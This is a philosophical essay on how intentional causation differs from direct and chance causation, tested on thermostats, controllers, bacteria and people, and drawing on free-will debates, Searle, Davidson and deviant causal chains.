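# Intentional and direct causation: what separates thermostats and agents from chance processes

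## The question, and six systems to test answers on

In philosophy, intentional causation occurs when a representation of an outcome helps produce that outcome. For example, a person who feels cold thinks of a warmer room and turns up the heater, and the room warms. In direct causation, no representation of the outcome helps produce it, as when the morning sun warms the same room. This kind of contrast offers one way to describe how a person making a decision differs from a falling stone.

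A case from the internet forum LessWrong challenges the more familiar idea that the stone is predictable and the person is not. It comes from the comments on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post about a puzzle in which a highly accurate predictor has already guessed what you will choose. One commenter held that if the predictor knows exactly how you work, you make no decision at all. Another replied with the example of Sam, who climbs to the roof of a high building, steps off the edge, and accelerates towards the ground. If someone could have predicted all three, is there still a useful distinction among them?

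Most people will say yes, and will separate the acceleration from the climb and the step. Predictability can't be the reason, because the case stipulates that all three are equally predictable. The questioner hinted that ballistics is enough to forecast the acceleration, while forecasting the climb and the step requires knowing something more. Someone later in the thread suggested what that is. On this suggestion, we can tell whether an event is a decision by checking whether the causal chain leading to it includes a model of the problem and a weighing of values. The commenters then applied this test to a thermostat and immediately ran into difficulties.

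### The six systems

Any proposed line has to sort cases, and six of them cover most of the ground.

A stone falls from a cliff. Gravity and air resistance determine its path, and nothing in the stone represents the ground below.

A ball runs round a roulette wheel and drops into a pocket. Nobody at the table can predict which one, though the ball obeys the same mechanics as the stone. The decay of a radioactive atom is a purer case of chance because, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom beforehand determines when it will decay.

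A marble released from any point on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if nudged. From the outside this looks much like the pursuit of a goal, so critics have used a rock in a bowl as an objection to proposed tests for agency. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied in an online exchange that a rock has no actions, and that a human has none either under a sufficiently deterministic description. To talk about actions, we need a coarser model of the world that allows for alternatives. But allowing for alternatives is not enough, because a rock balanced on a mountain peak might roll down either side, and nobody would call those its possible actions. This seems right, but it doesn't say what a coarse description of a person contains that a coarse description of the marble leaves out, and representation is one candidate.

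The other three systems all heat a room to 20 °C. In a bimetallic thermostat, a strip made of two bonded metals bends as it warms, because the metals expand at different rates. Above the temperature set on the dial, the bend opens an electrical contact and the heater stops. As the room cools, the strip straightens, the contact closes, and the heater starts again.

A forecasting controller uses a numerical model of the house and a weather forecast. Every few minutes it computes how warm the room would become under several heating schedules, scores each result for comfort and cost, and runs the schedule with the best score.

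The sixth system is a person at the heater's knob who notices the chill, wants the room at 20 °C and believes that turning the knob will get it there. On a mild day, the temperature record might look much the same for any of these three systems. Any difference in kind between them lies in how the room became warm.

### Causes, determinism and chance

In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, the philosopher Jim Woodward starts from the idea that causes are potential means of manipulating their effects. One thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention sets the first variable from outside, so that any change in the second can come only through the first.

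His example is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer reading and also brings storms, so low readings and storms go together. If a randomising device, independent of the weather, sets the reading high or low, storms no longer follow the reading, so the barometer does not cause them. Changing the reading by changing the air pressure would be a badly designed experiment. It would make the barometer seem to cause storms, because air pressure also affects storms by a path that bypasses the barometer. An intervention need not be a human act or something anyone could carry out, because the test is what would happen if it occurred.

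The definition is circular in that it explains causes by interventions and interventions in causal terms. Woodward accepts that it does not reduce causation to something else, but maintains that it is still informative. Causal process theories reject some of its consequences, because they require a cause to be joined to its effect by a continuous process that carries something like energy or momentum. Woodward's counterexample is the bacterium *E. coli*, in which lactose switches on production of the enzyme that digests it by disabling an agent that would otherwise block production. No energy or force passes from the lactose to the enzyme, yet changing the lactose changes whether the enzyme appears, and biologists treat the relation as causal. The heating systems also need a definition that allows causation without transmission, because when a thermostat's contact opens and the room stops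 warming, the contact has transmitted nothing to the room.

Determinism is different from causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it, roughly, as the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Determinism is also different from predictability, though people often confuse the two. In some deterministic systems, small differences in starting conditions can grow so fast that no finite observer could forecast their behavior, and parts of a world without determinism might be easy to forecast. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. Determinism doesn't imply this, because people's actions may be among the causes of those events.

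A chance process is one whose outcome the past does not determine, or one that people treat as undetermined because they do not know its causes. The roulette wheel is a chance process in the second sense. A philosophy text from Lander University explains that, according to the determinist, someone who knew a coin's exact shape and mass, the force of the throw, the wind and the humidity could predict exactly whether it would land heads or tails. The same is true of the roulette ball and wheel if classical physics fully describes them.

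More knowledge may not help predict when the atom will decay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* counts the probabilities in radioactive decay and quantum mechanics among the best candidates for basic chance. On orthodox and local assumptions, Bell's theorem and related results rule out the idea that these probabilities only reflect ignorance of some hidden property. Physicists still dispute how to interpret quantum mechanics, and the "many-worlds" interpretation has no basic chance.

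The same entry treats chance as a property of the process, and the outcome alone isn't enough to identify it. A tossed coin and a coin laid on the table may both show heads, but only the tossed one does so by chance. Similarly, knowing that a room is warm doesn't tell us whether it became warm by chance.

### The proposed line

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be right or wrong, or fulfilled or unfulfilled. If the person at the heater believes that the room is at 17 °C when it is at 19 °C, her belief is wrong. If she wants the room to be at 20 °C, her desire is unfulfilled until it reaches that temperature. The content of a representation is the situation it represents, either as already the case or as something to bring about.

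In direct causation, no state that represents the effect plays a part. In intentional causation, a state causes what it represents, or is caused by it, because of the state's content. The definition includes both directions to cover wanting, as when a wish for warmth produces warmth, and perceiving, as when a chill in the air produces the perception of a chill. The term "intentional causation" comes from the philosopher John Searle, whose own theory is stricter.

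Intentional causation is causation in which the effect comes about through a representation. "Intentional" here has the philosophical sense of being about something, not the everyday sense of "on purpose". The representation need not be conscious, and nobody needs to have deliberated. A driver who brakes for a red light while deep in conversation may well be responding to a representation of the light without thinking about it.

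The phrase "because of the content" is important because an inner state could describe an effect, and help to cause it, without the description making any difference. A written note is not an inner state, but it illustrates the possibility. If someone ties a note reading "break this window" to a brick and throws it through a window, the note describes the effect and adds a few grams to the blow, but a blank sheet of the same weight would have done the same.

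A representation can also be present and have very little effect on the outcome. A gambler who longs for red and gets red had the outcome in mind, but the longing had almost no influence on the ball. *Luck and intentional action*, a study of how people judge such cases, reports that when people deny that someone brought about a lucky outcome intentionally, they also deny that it happened because of that person's desire. This suggests that the causal link between desire and outcome matters to the everyday concept of "intentionally" too, though that concept may or may not match a real division in nature.

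We can use interventions to distinguish Sam's climb from his acceleration. He does not climb if we convince him beforehand that the door to the roof is locked, and he does not step off if we give him a reason to stay alive. Once he is in the air, changing his mind does not affect gravity's pull on him, and a sack of sand would fall in much the same way. This difference does not make the climb less predictable than the fall.

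If Sam stepped off in order to fall, he represented the fall beforehand, and that representation helped to produce it. His acceleration then has an earlier intentional cause, but the link from the step to the acceleration is still direct. So the distinction applies primarily to parts of a causal history, and the history of one event can include parts of both kinds. This will matter for the thermostat, whose causal history includes an engineer and a householder.

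### The other meaning of "direct"

Researchers who build causal models use "direct cause" in a technical sense that has nothing to do with representation. For them a direct cause is one that acts without passing through any other variable in the model. Woodward defines it by a combination of interventions. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while further interventions hold all the other variables still. Write Z for those other variables and do(…) for setting a value by intervention. Then the condition is that, for some values x, x′ and z,

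P(Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′), do(Z = z)).

His example shows why this notion is useful. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two influences cancel exactly, putting women on the pill doesn't change their overall risk, so the pill has no total effect on thrombosis. But the pill is still a direct cause, because it changes the risk when pregnancy is held fixed.

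A row of twenty dominoes shows how this sense of "direct" differs from the one that contrasts with "intentional". In the technical sense, whether the first domino is a direct cause of the last depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model has a variable for every domino, the first is not a direct cause of the last, because holding the nineteenth upright stops the first from affecting the last. If the model has variables for only the first and last, the first is a direct cause. In the sense opposed to intentional causation, the whole row falls by direct causation under either model, because no domino represents the fall of another. A cause can also be direct in the technical sense and still be intentional. In a model that contains only a person's intention to turn the knob and the turning of it, the intention is a direct cause in the technical sense, and this is a standard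 example of intentional causation.

### What remains to settle

In the most general sense, an agent is something that acts rather than merely undergoes events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that enters into a causal relation acts on something. In this sense, the stone acts on the ground it hits. The usual sense is much narrower and covers only beings that perform intentional actions. On the standard theory in the philosophy of action, a movement is an intentional action if desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. Most philosophers take these states to be representations, so the standard theory is close to the distinction proposed here.

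Theorists dispute this line in two ways. Some hold that organisms as simple as bacteria are agents because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings so as to stay in existence, and that they do this without representing any goal. If they are right, only some agents have representations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to a system when doing so yields successful predictions. Most defenders of the standard theory also require inner states that really have the ascribed content, so a heating controller can pass Dennett's test much more easily than theirs.

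The first question is where the line between direct and intentional causation falls. The stone and the roulette ball are plainly on the direct side and the person is on the intentional side, but the marble, the thermostat and the forecasting controller are open to argument. The second question is whether what a system represents affects what it does. Persuading Sam that the door is locked also changes his brain, and a sceptic will say that only the physical change has any effect, not the content of his belief. The third question is what follows for AI systems, whose behaviour can look thoroughly purposive even when it is uncertain whether anything inside them represents the outcomes they produce.

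## Choice, determinism and chance

Sam's climb to the roof and his fall from it may be equally predictable, so predictability can't be what separates a decision from a mere event. An old argument, however, would leave nothing to separate. It concludes that nobody ever makes a choice, whether or not the world is deterministic:

1. Earlier events, together with the laws of nature, either determine what a person does or they don't.
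2. If they do, what she does is not up to her.
3. If they don't, what she does is a matter of luck, and so it is not up to her either.
4. A choice has to be up to the person who makes it.
5. So nobody ever makes a choice.

Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, discusses a close relative of this argument as the "standard argument" against free will.

The case against determined choices is that nobody can change the distant past or the laws of nature. Suppose that these determine that the person at the heater turns the knob at noon. For her to leave it alone, the past or the laws would have to be different, and she has no power over either. Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism rules out free will, often rely on a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* spells out: if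 it is not up to someone whether an event occurs, and not up to her whether that event leads to her action, then her action is not up to her.

The case against undetermined choices goes back at least to David Hume. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that an action reflects well or badly on a person only if it comes from something in her character. The American philosopher Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, made a similar point in *Mind* in 1934. He wrote that so far as an action is undetermined, it is as if a man's legs had suddenly carried him off somewhere he did not want to go. Both philosophers thought that free action requires determination, so they accepted that undetermined actions are a matter of luck but held that determined actions can be up to us.

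Peter van Inwagen turned the point about luck into a thought experiment, which Potter retells using a holiday as the example. Jane is torn between Hawaii and Colorado, and after long thought she picks Hawaii. God then returns the universe to one minute before her decision and replays it hundreds of times. If nothing determines her decision, she will pick Hawaii in some replays and Colorado in others, and the proportion will settle towards some figure, say 57% for Hawaii. Van Inwagen expects that after watching 726 replays, we will think the outcome of the 727th is due simply to chance. But the original decision was no different from a replay, so it was due to chance too.

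The replays show only that nothing in place beforehand guaranteed Jane's decision, which is what "undetermined" means. The argument also needs a step that Moore states in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*: if the agent's states do not determine whether an action occurs, its occurrence is beyond her control. Defenders of undetermined choices dispute this step.

### If earlier events determine the choice

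The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. Compatibilists think a determined action can still be up to the person who performs it, depending on how the past determined it. If the person at the heater turns the knob because she is cold, and would have left it alone if she had been comfortable, her own beliefs and wants settle what happens. Her beliefs and wants don't settle it if someone grabs her hand and turns the knob with it.

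Compatibilists then have to explain which causal histories allow a choice to be someone's own. Her wish for warmth has causes too. If a hypnotist had planted it the night before, she would still be acting on her own wish, and she would not have turned the knob without it, but many people would hesitate to call the choice hers. Compatibilists need to identify a difference between the hypnotist and an ordinary upbringing, and they can't say that only the hypnotist determined what she did.

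The philosopher Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, thinks that a compatibilist account of freedom also fails to address a puzzle about having more than one option at all. The puzzle begins with how we evaluate options. Jack normally takes the bus to town for £2, but he could hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire it only if he were immensely rich, yet nobody advises him to take the limousine on the grounds that he would then be rich. We treat the option as an intervention, considering its effects and ignoring what would have caused him to take it.

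Determinism makes it hard to judge a choice consistently by asking what would have happened if it had been different. Jocasta believes that the world follows certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and she answers "yes", wanting only to tell the truth. If she had answered "no" and we keep the past as it was, her answer would have broken the laws, and so it would have been true. If we keep the laws instead, the whole past would have been different, and the same problem returns when someone asks her about a past event that would have changed. To get the sensible verdict that "no" was the wrong answer, we would have to change her answer while keeping both the laws and the past, which determinism doesn't allow. Randomness doesn't help either, because when we ask what Jocasta should say, we aren't asking how some chance process in her ought to turn out. So our choices seem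 to be neither determined nor random.

Schwarz's solution is to imagine building a robot. Its processor selects among commands X₁, X₂ and so on, each of which normally sends current down a particular wire. Its database records what tends to follow each command. X₂, for instance, usually raises the left arm, but if a wall is in the way, it presses the arm against the wall. The database contains nothing about what leads the processor to select X₂. If it did, the robot might select X₂ merely because doing so would be a sign of a past it preferred, although it can't affect the past. The robot therefore represents its commands as having effects and no causes, although an engineer watching from outside would find ordinary causes for every command. It doesn't represent them as random either, since the database has no information about how they are selected.

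Schwarz suspects that evolution has designed us in roughly this way. If so, this explains why choices seem to come from outside the causal order, although none do. He regards this picture of choice as a fiction, but one we may be unable to do without. His account explains well why people deliberate as if several options were open. An incompatibilist will answer that the options must actually be open, and Schwarz's robot does not show that they are.

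### If nothing determines the choice

In the free will debate, "libertarians" are incompatibilists who believe that we have free will. Event-causal libertarians hold that a person's reasons cause her choice without making it inevitable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elena has fairly strong reasons for one course of action and weaker reasons for another. Until she decides, there is some chance that she will choose either one, and her reasons for the one she chooses will be among the causes of her decision. On this view, an undetermined choice can be up to her because it still comes from her reasons.

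Robert Kane defends the idea with the case of a man who swings at a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it, when it is undetermined whether the glass will break. If it breaks, the man broke it, and he may well be responsible. This seems right, and it shows that some chance between an effort and its result need not cancel responsibility. But the man is responsible because he made the effort freely. To apply the idea to a moral struggle, Kane says the person tries to make both choices at once, so whichever she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. Trying to make two incompatible choices doesn't seem rational, and Kane still has to explain what makes the efforts free.

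Alfred Mele answers that Elena bears some responsibility for the chances of her deciding one way or the other now, because her past decisions shaped her character and, with it, those chances. Her earliest decisions can't get their freedom from earlier ones, but a small child needs only a little responsibility, and luck is less of a threat to that. Mele suggests that a boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves some credit, even if there was a chance that he would snatch it.

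Potter objects to the replay argument itself because it treats Jane's decision as a draw from odds that existed before she began to think. According to Potter, Jane gives her reasons their weights while she deliberates. Neuroscientific models of decision-making, in which evidence builds up noisily for several options at once until one reaches a threshold, fit this description. Any series of replays will produce some ratio of Hawaii to Colorado, but that ratio need not reveal odds that existed before she deliberated.

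This is a good objection to the image of a roulette wheel in Jane's head, but it doesn't remove the luck. If her weighing drifts towards Hawaii in one replay and Colorado in another, from exactly the same start, nothing about her at the start accounts for the difference. Potter grants that she lacks complete control over the weighing, but replies that a person can control a process noisily without losing control of it. That reply explains convincingly why Jane doesn't end up in Afghanistan, where she has no wish to go, but it is less convincing on the point at issue, which is why she picks Hawaii over Colorado.

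Event-causal libertarians also have to explain what indeterminism adds. If Elena's reasons only make her choice likely, it is hard to see how she has more control than she would if they determined it. The usual answer is that indeterminism gives her an opportunity to do otherwise, and that someone who can exercise control in either of two ways has more of it than someone who can exercise it in only one.

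### The agent as a cause

Agent-causal libertarians object to how the argument sorts the possibilities. They say that events that nothing earlier determined include events that a person herself causes, as well as events like the decay of an atom. Timothy O'Connor's *Agent causation* describes people as "not wholly moved movers". When lightning starts a fire, one event causes another. In agent causation the cause is a person, and her causing something does not consist in an event inside her, such as the onset of a desire, causing it. On O'Connor's view, to decide freely is to cause oneself to have an intention.

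He then has to explain how anyone acts for a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes that a desire explains a decision if the person already had the desire and believed that the action would help to satisfy it, and if the intention she causes is an intention to act in order to satisfy it. The desire need not cause anything. The entry compares this with a brush fire. Dry brush can explain why a flash of lightning started a fire, but surely only if the dryness had some causal influence. A desire with no influence on the decision explains it no better than the note tied to the brick explains the broken window. Randolph Clarke's version avoids the problem by making both the person and her reasons causes of the decision, though philosophers dispute whether the two kinds of causation can be combined.

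The problem of luck also returns. Leo causes himself to decide to tell the truth. If nothing determined this, there is a possible world with exactly the same history in which he causes himself to decide to lie, so nothing beforehand explains the difference. An agent-causalist can reply that the difference isn't luck, because it is a difference in how Leo exercises his free will. The reply is consistent, but it assumes that causing a decision in this special sense means controlling it, which critics doubt.

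Many philosophers also find it mysterious that a person could cause something without any change in her doing the causing. Some, including O'Connor, now answer that all causation is ultimately by things, and that events cause nothing on their own. This makes agent causation less unusual, but it also means that an electron may be an undetermined cause of what it does, just as a person is. The entry suggests that a free agent may differ from an electron in being purposive, rather than in being the ultimate source of what she does. If that is right, agent causation can't replace an account of what makes a cause purposive.

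### How much a heater's behaviour depends on the cold

If chance can play a part in choice, it matters what the chance settles. Suppose that a room is too cold on half of all occasions, and compare two heaters. One is switched by a coin toss on each occasion. The other has a thermostat that errs 5% of the time, equally often in each direction. Write N for whether the room needs heat and H for whether the heater is on. The mutual information between N and H measures, in bits, how much you learn about one by observing the other. For an error rate e, it is

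I(N; H) = 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The coin-run heater is wrong half the time, so e = 0.5, h(e) = 1, and it carries 0 bits of information about the need for heat. Although it is also right half the time, you can't learn anything about the room from seeing that it is on. For the thermostat, e = 0.05 and h(e) is about 0.29, so it carries about 0.71 bits.

These figures don't depend on whether the world is deterministic. A heater on a fixed timetable is predictable, but if the timetable is unrelated to the cold spells, it also carries 0 bits. The thermostat carries 0.71 bits whether its errors come from quantum noise or from a dirty contact whose misfires a physicist could have predicted.

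A system's behaviour can carry information about its conditions without the system choosing anything. If a pond freezes exactly when the air is cold, and the air is cold half the time, its freezing carries a full bit of information about the cold, which is more than the thermostat's behaviour carries. So does the behaviour of a heater wired backwards, which comes on exactly when the room is already warm enough. Mutual information measures how closely one thing depends on another, but not whether the response serves a goal or whether anything inside the system represents one.

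### Chance as a tool

The coin-run heater is useless because chance determines what should depend on the temperature. Chance can be useful elsewhere in a control system. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs of about a second. Between runs it tumbles briefly, which turns it in a new, nearly random direction. As it swims, its receptors and the slower chemistry behind them detect whether the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising or falling. When the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so runs toward higher concentrations last longer.

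A simplified calculation shows how this moves the bacterium towards food. Suppose that it can swim only towards the food or away from it, that each tumble picks one of these directions at random, and that runs last 1.5 seconds on average towards the food and 1 second away from it. If we ignore the time spent tumbling, the bacterium swims towards the food 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time, so on average it drifts towards the food at a fifth of its swimming speed. This drift occurs even though each new direction is unrelated to where the food is, because the next tumble tends to come later when the bacterium is swimming towards the food. The random turns let the bacterium search without locating the food first.

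Winfield (2006), in *On free will and noisy brains*, points out that chance also affects an ordinary thermostat. When the temperature is almost exactly at the switching point, electrical noise determines whether the heater comes on. He compares this to an animal whose reasons to fight and to flee are perfectly balanced. An animal that dithers will probably die, so noise in its brain helps by tipping the decision. Winfield suggests that brains evolved to be noisy for this reason, and that perhaps this is what free will is. The thermostat gives that conclusion little support, because noise decides only when it makes almost no difference to the room whether the heater starts now or a minute later, and because the same kind of noise could tip a rock balanced on a mountain peak.

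Potter describes subtler uses of randomness in brains. When an animal's actions keep failing to meet its goals, a chemical called norepinephrine can shake networks of neurons out of their settled patterns. This random disruption brings up other possible actions, which the animal then evaluates. Randomness can also make an animal or a person harder for an opponent to predict. A commenter on Winfield's post recalled that submarine commanders in the Second World War threw dice to choose their patrol routes.

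Someone who decides to toss a coin uses chance knowingly. Suppose the person at the heater can't decide whether to stay in or go out, and settles on staying in if the coin lands heads. She tosses it because she thinks this will end her indecision. The coin's fall is direct causation, because nothing in the coin represents her evening. What she does next depends on both how the coin landed and what she takes heads to mean. If she had let heads stand for going out, the same toss would have led her to go out. Chance affects her choice here only because she decided to use the coin, and she can still ignore the result.

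### Whether choice requires indeterminism

Unpredictability isn't enough for choice, since the roulette ball and the coin-run heater are unpredictable but don't choose. Genuine indeterminism isn't enough either, because a decaying atom has it but doesn't compare possible outcomes. Libertarians still hold that choice requires indeterminism, which compatibilists deny. The philosopher of biology Hugh Desmond goes further than most compatibilists in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*. He thinks of agency as weighing several goals against each other, and holds that some input must always tip the balance, or else the result is noise and the organism has not decided anything.

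Desmond's test case is again *E. coli*, which has different receptors for different chemicals and pauses when their signals conflict. He thinks the pause may show that two goals are in balance. Whether the bacterium then deliberates depends on whether natural selection has already fixed how it resolves such conflicts, and biologists don't yet know if it has. On this view, Potter's noisy deliberation would count as agency only to the extent that something other than the noise decides the outcome.

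Physics does not settle the dispute, since physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that there is currently no good evidence that determinism is true. Libertarians also need indeterminism at particular points in the brain, usually at the moment of decision, and neuroscience offers little evidence for or against that. Noise in neurons does not show indeterminism, because a deterministic process can look just as noisy. Potter argues from physics that the brain is indeterministic, but that argument is controversial.

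Some libertarians appeal instead to what it feels like to choose. When we make a decision, nothing seems to have settled it in advance. Schwarz's robot weakens this appeal, because the robot would represent its commands as uncaused even if earlier events had determined them all.

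## What intentional causation is

A choice may differ from a mere event in what causes it, since neither predictability nor chance separates the two. The philosopher John Searle developed one version of this idea in *Intentionality* (1983), whose fourth chapter is called *Intentional causation*. The causation can run from mind to world or from world to mind. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of University of Western Ontario course notes on a later book of Searle's, gives an example of each. A desire for water can cause someone to drink, and the cat's being on the mat can cause someone to see it there.

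### Satisfaction, fit and self-reference

Searle uses the term "conditions of satisfaction" for what must be true for a mental state to succeed. A belief that the room is warm and a desire for it to be warm both succeed if the room is warm. An intention to warm the room succeeds only if the person carries it out. Anxiety that isn't about anything has no conditions of satisfaction.

Direction of fit concerns which side is at fault when a state and the world don't match. In Elizabeth Anscombe's classic illustration, from *Intention* (1957), a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's record. Beliefs are like the record, since they are supposed to match the world, and Searle says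 they have a mind-to-world direction of fit. Desires and intentions are like the shopping list and have a world-to-mind direction of fit.

Desires and intentions differ in another way. Suppose the person at the heater wants the room to be warm, and the sun warms it before she gets up. She has what she wanted. As Kissine points out in a discussion of Searle, it makes no difference to a desire what brings about its satisfaction. But if she intended to warm the room herself, she hasn't carried out her intention. Searle concludes that the content of an intention includes the intention's own causal role. He analyses an intention to raise one's arm roughly like this:

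prior intention (I raise my arm, and this prior intention causes me to raise my arm).

He treats seeing in a similar way:

visual experience (the cat is on the mat, and its being there causes this visual experience).

Causal self-reference means that an experience counts as seeing something only if that thing causes the experience. Suppose that a hologram of a cat on a mat hides a real cat sitting in the same position. Someone looking at the mat has an experience that matches the scene, but she isn't seeing the real cat, because it isn't causing her experience.

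| State | What has to be so for it to succeed | Direction of fit | Direction of the required causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | What it represents is true | Mind to world | None required |
| Desire | What it represents comes about | World to mind | None required |
| Visual experience | The scene is as it appears, and causes the experience | Mind to world | World to mind |
| Memory | The event happened, and causes the memory | Mind to world | World to mind |
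| Intention | The person does what she intends, because she intends it | World to mind | Mind to world |

Searle also distinguishes a prior intention, which someone forms before acting, from an intention in action, which is close to what we ordinarily call trying. Baumgartner and Klawitter explain in *Intentionality of perception* that, for Searle, every intentional action includes an intention in action, but not all of them have a prior intention. A driver who brakes for a red light while deep in conversation may never have planned to brake, but she still tried to stop the car. When someone deliberates, the usual order is beliefs and desires, then a prior intention, then an intention in action, then a bodily movement.

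In the 1983 book, Searle also requires the content to be causally relevant, which the words on the note tied to the brick were not. He distinguishes the original intentionality of mental states from the derived intentionality of words, which mean something only because people use them to mean it.

He doesn't require the causation to be deterministic. In the later book he describes several "gaps", such as the one between someone's reasons for voting to strike and her decision to do so, or between deciding to write a book and starting it. We don't normally experience the earlier stage as enough to bring about the next one. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that someone who has opened a window to air the room has bridged the gaps, and that in a sense her intention and other motives were sufficient for what she did. The definition of intentional causation is compatible with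 either view.

### Searle's quarrel with the billiard balls

Philosophers often illustrate causation with one billiard ball striking another, after which the second starts to move. On a traditional view that goes back to Hume, someone watching observes only that one event follows the other, and never observes the first ball making the second move. Those who hold this view usually also claim that whenever one event causes another, some general law connects events of those kinds, and that causes and effects are logically independent.

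Searle thinks this picture is wrong about perception and action. When a person raises her arm, she experiences herself as making it go up. She doesn't observe an intention and then a movement, and infer that one caused the other. She can also know that she drank because she was thirsty without knowing any law that connects thirst with drinking. Her intention to raise her arm is not logically independent of its effect, because we can't say what the intention is without mentioning the raising of her arm.

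Searle hopes to show in this way that intentionality is part of the natural world. In a review of *Intentionality*, Mohanty calls the link between intentionality and causality the most novel and controversial part of the theory.

Searle's appeal to experience is open to doubt. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, a paper on the causal theory of action, mentions a 1963 experiment in which people unknowingly watched someone else's hand move exactly as their own did. They strongly believed they were seeing themselves move their own hand. Searle can accept that such experiences are sometimes mistaken, as visual experiences are, but then the experience of causing a movement doesn't prove that one caused it. Woodward's test provides independent evidence, because we can ask whether the movement would have been different if an intervention had changed the intention. The test doesn't require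 a law connecting the intention to the movement, so Searle may be right about laws even if he relies too much on experience.

### Davidson: reasons as causes

Searle was writing after a long argument about whether reasons can be causes. When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers thought they could not. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on how the causal view lost and regained support, gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. Philosophers who rejected the causal view agreed that his decision explains his kneeling, but denied that it explains it by causing it. Davidson argued that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation, and his paper made this the dominant view.

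According to Davidson, the reason for an action consists of a "pro attitude" and a belief. A pro attitude can be a desire, a moral view, an economic prejudice or anything else that inclines someone towards actions of a certain kind. The belief is that the action is of that kind. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) uses the example of flipping a switch. Someone is in favour of lighting up the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it up. Davidson calls this combination a primary reason.

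The belief has to concern the action under the right description. Suppose flipping the switch also alerts a burglar outside. On Davidson's view, flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are a single event. The person flipped the switch intentionally but didn't alert the burglar intentionally, because she had no belief about alerting anyone.

A primary reason explains an action partly by showing what counted in favor of it from the agent's point of view, or what "the agent saw, or thought he saw" in it, as Davidson put it (quoted in O'Brien, *Davidson on Justification and Rationalization*). The reason also causes the action. Davidson held that only events can be causes, and beliefs and desires are states, so strictly the cause is the onset of one of these states. For instance, someone may have wanted all day to see properly, and flipped the light switch when she noticed that it was getting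 dark.

Davidson also had to answer the "logical connection" argument, which Speaks (2004), in notes on Davidson's paper, lists among the traditional objections to causal theories. The argument is that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that wanting to turn on a light isn't independent of turning it on. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas causation holds between events. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B". "The cause of B caused B" is trivially true, but A still caused B. Searle instead accepts that an intention and its effect are logically related through the intention's content, and sees no reason why that should stop one from causing the other.

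Early in his career, Davidson thought that having an intention was just having a suitable belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers of action now disagree, because intentions seem to do things that beliefs and desires don't, such as holding long-term plans together and guiding movements once they have begun. Searle's theory also gives intentions a separate role. But Davidson's and Searle's theories both have trouble with the fact that an intention or desire can cause what it represents in the wrong way.

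### When the right cause works in the wrong way

Davidson himself described the best-known example in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hand loosens. He had a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally.

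Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In the climber's case, the deviance lies between his mental states and the movement of his hand, but it can also come after the movement. In another standard case, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally and wanted his enemy dead, but it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally.

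The climber's hand loosened partly because of the content of his desire. If he had wanted only a cup of tea, he would have kept his grip, because the thought of tea would not have unnerved him. Intervening on the content of his desire would therefore have changed what happened. So a state can cause what it represents, partly because of what it represents, without producing an intentional action.

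Searle's distinction between prior intentions and intentions in action offers one solution. The climber never tried to let go, so he had no intention in action. That diagnosis seems right, but in other cases someone does try, and the deviance occurs between the trying and the movement.

Christopher Peacocke described such a case in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and decides to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry it out. Her body then moves as she intended. Her intention has caused the movement it represents, and the match is not accidental. But Peacocke denies that she has acted, because the movement depends on the neurophysiologist's decision.

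### Attempts to define the right way

One proposal is that the movement must be sensitive to the details of the intention. This excludes the climber's case, because his nerves would have opened his hand even if he had wanted to loosen his grip by only an inch, or to wait until his partner was standing on a ledge. But it doesn't exclude the neurophysiologist's case. If the patient had intended to lift her left arm instead of her right, or to lift it more slowly, the neurophysiologist would have produced that movement instead.

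Others add that an intention must keep guiding the movement until it is complete. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, for example, require the agent to be "suitably guided" by a plan that forms part of her intention. An attack of nerves interrupts that guidance. But this requirement may bring back the original problem, because we now need to know what makes guidance suitable. The neurophysiologist could also keep reading the patient's intention as it develops and adjust the impulses from moment to moment, so that her intention would guide the whole movement, but still only through him.

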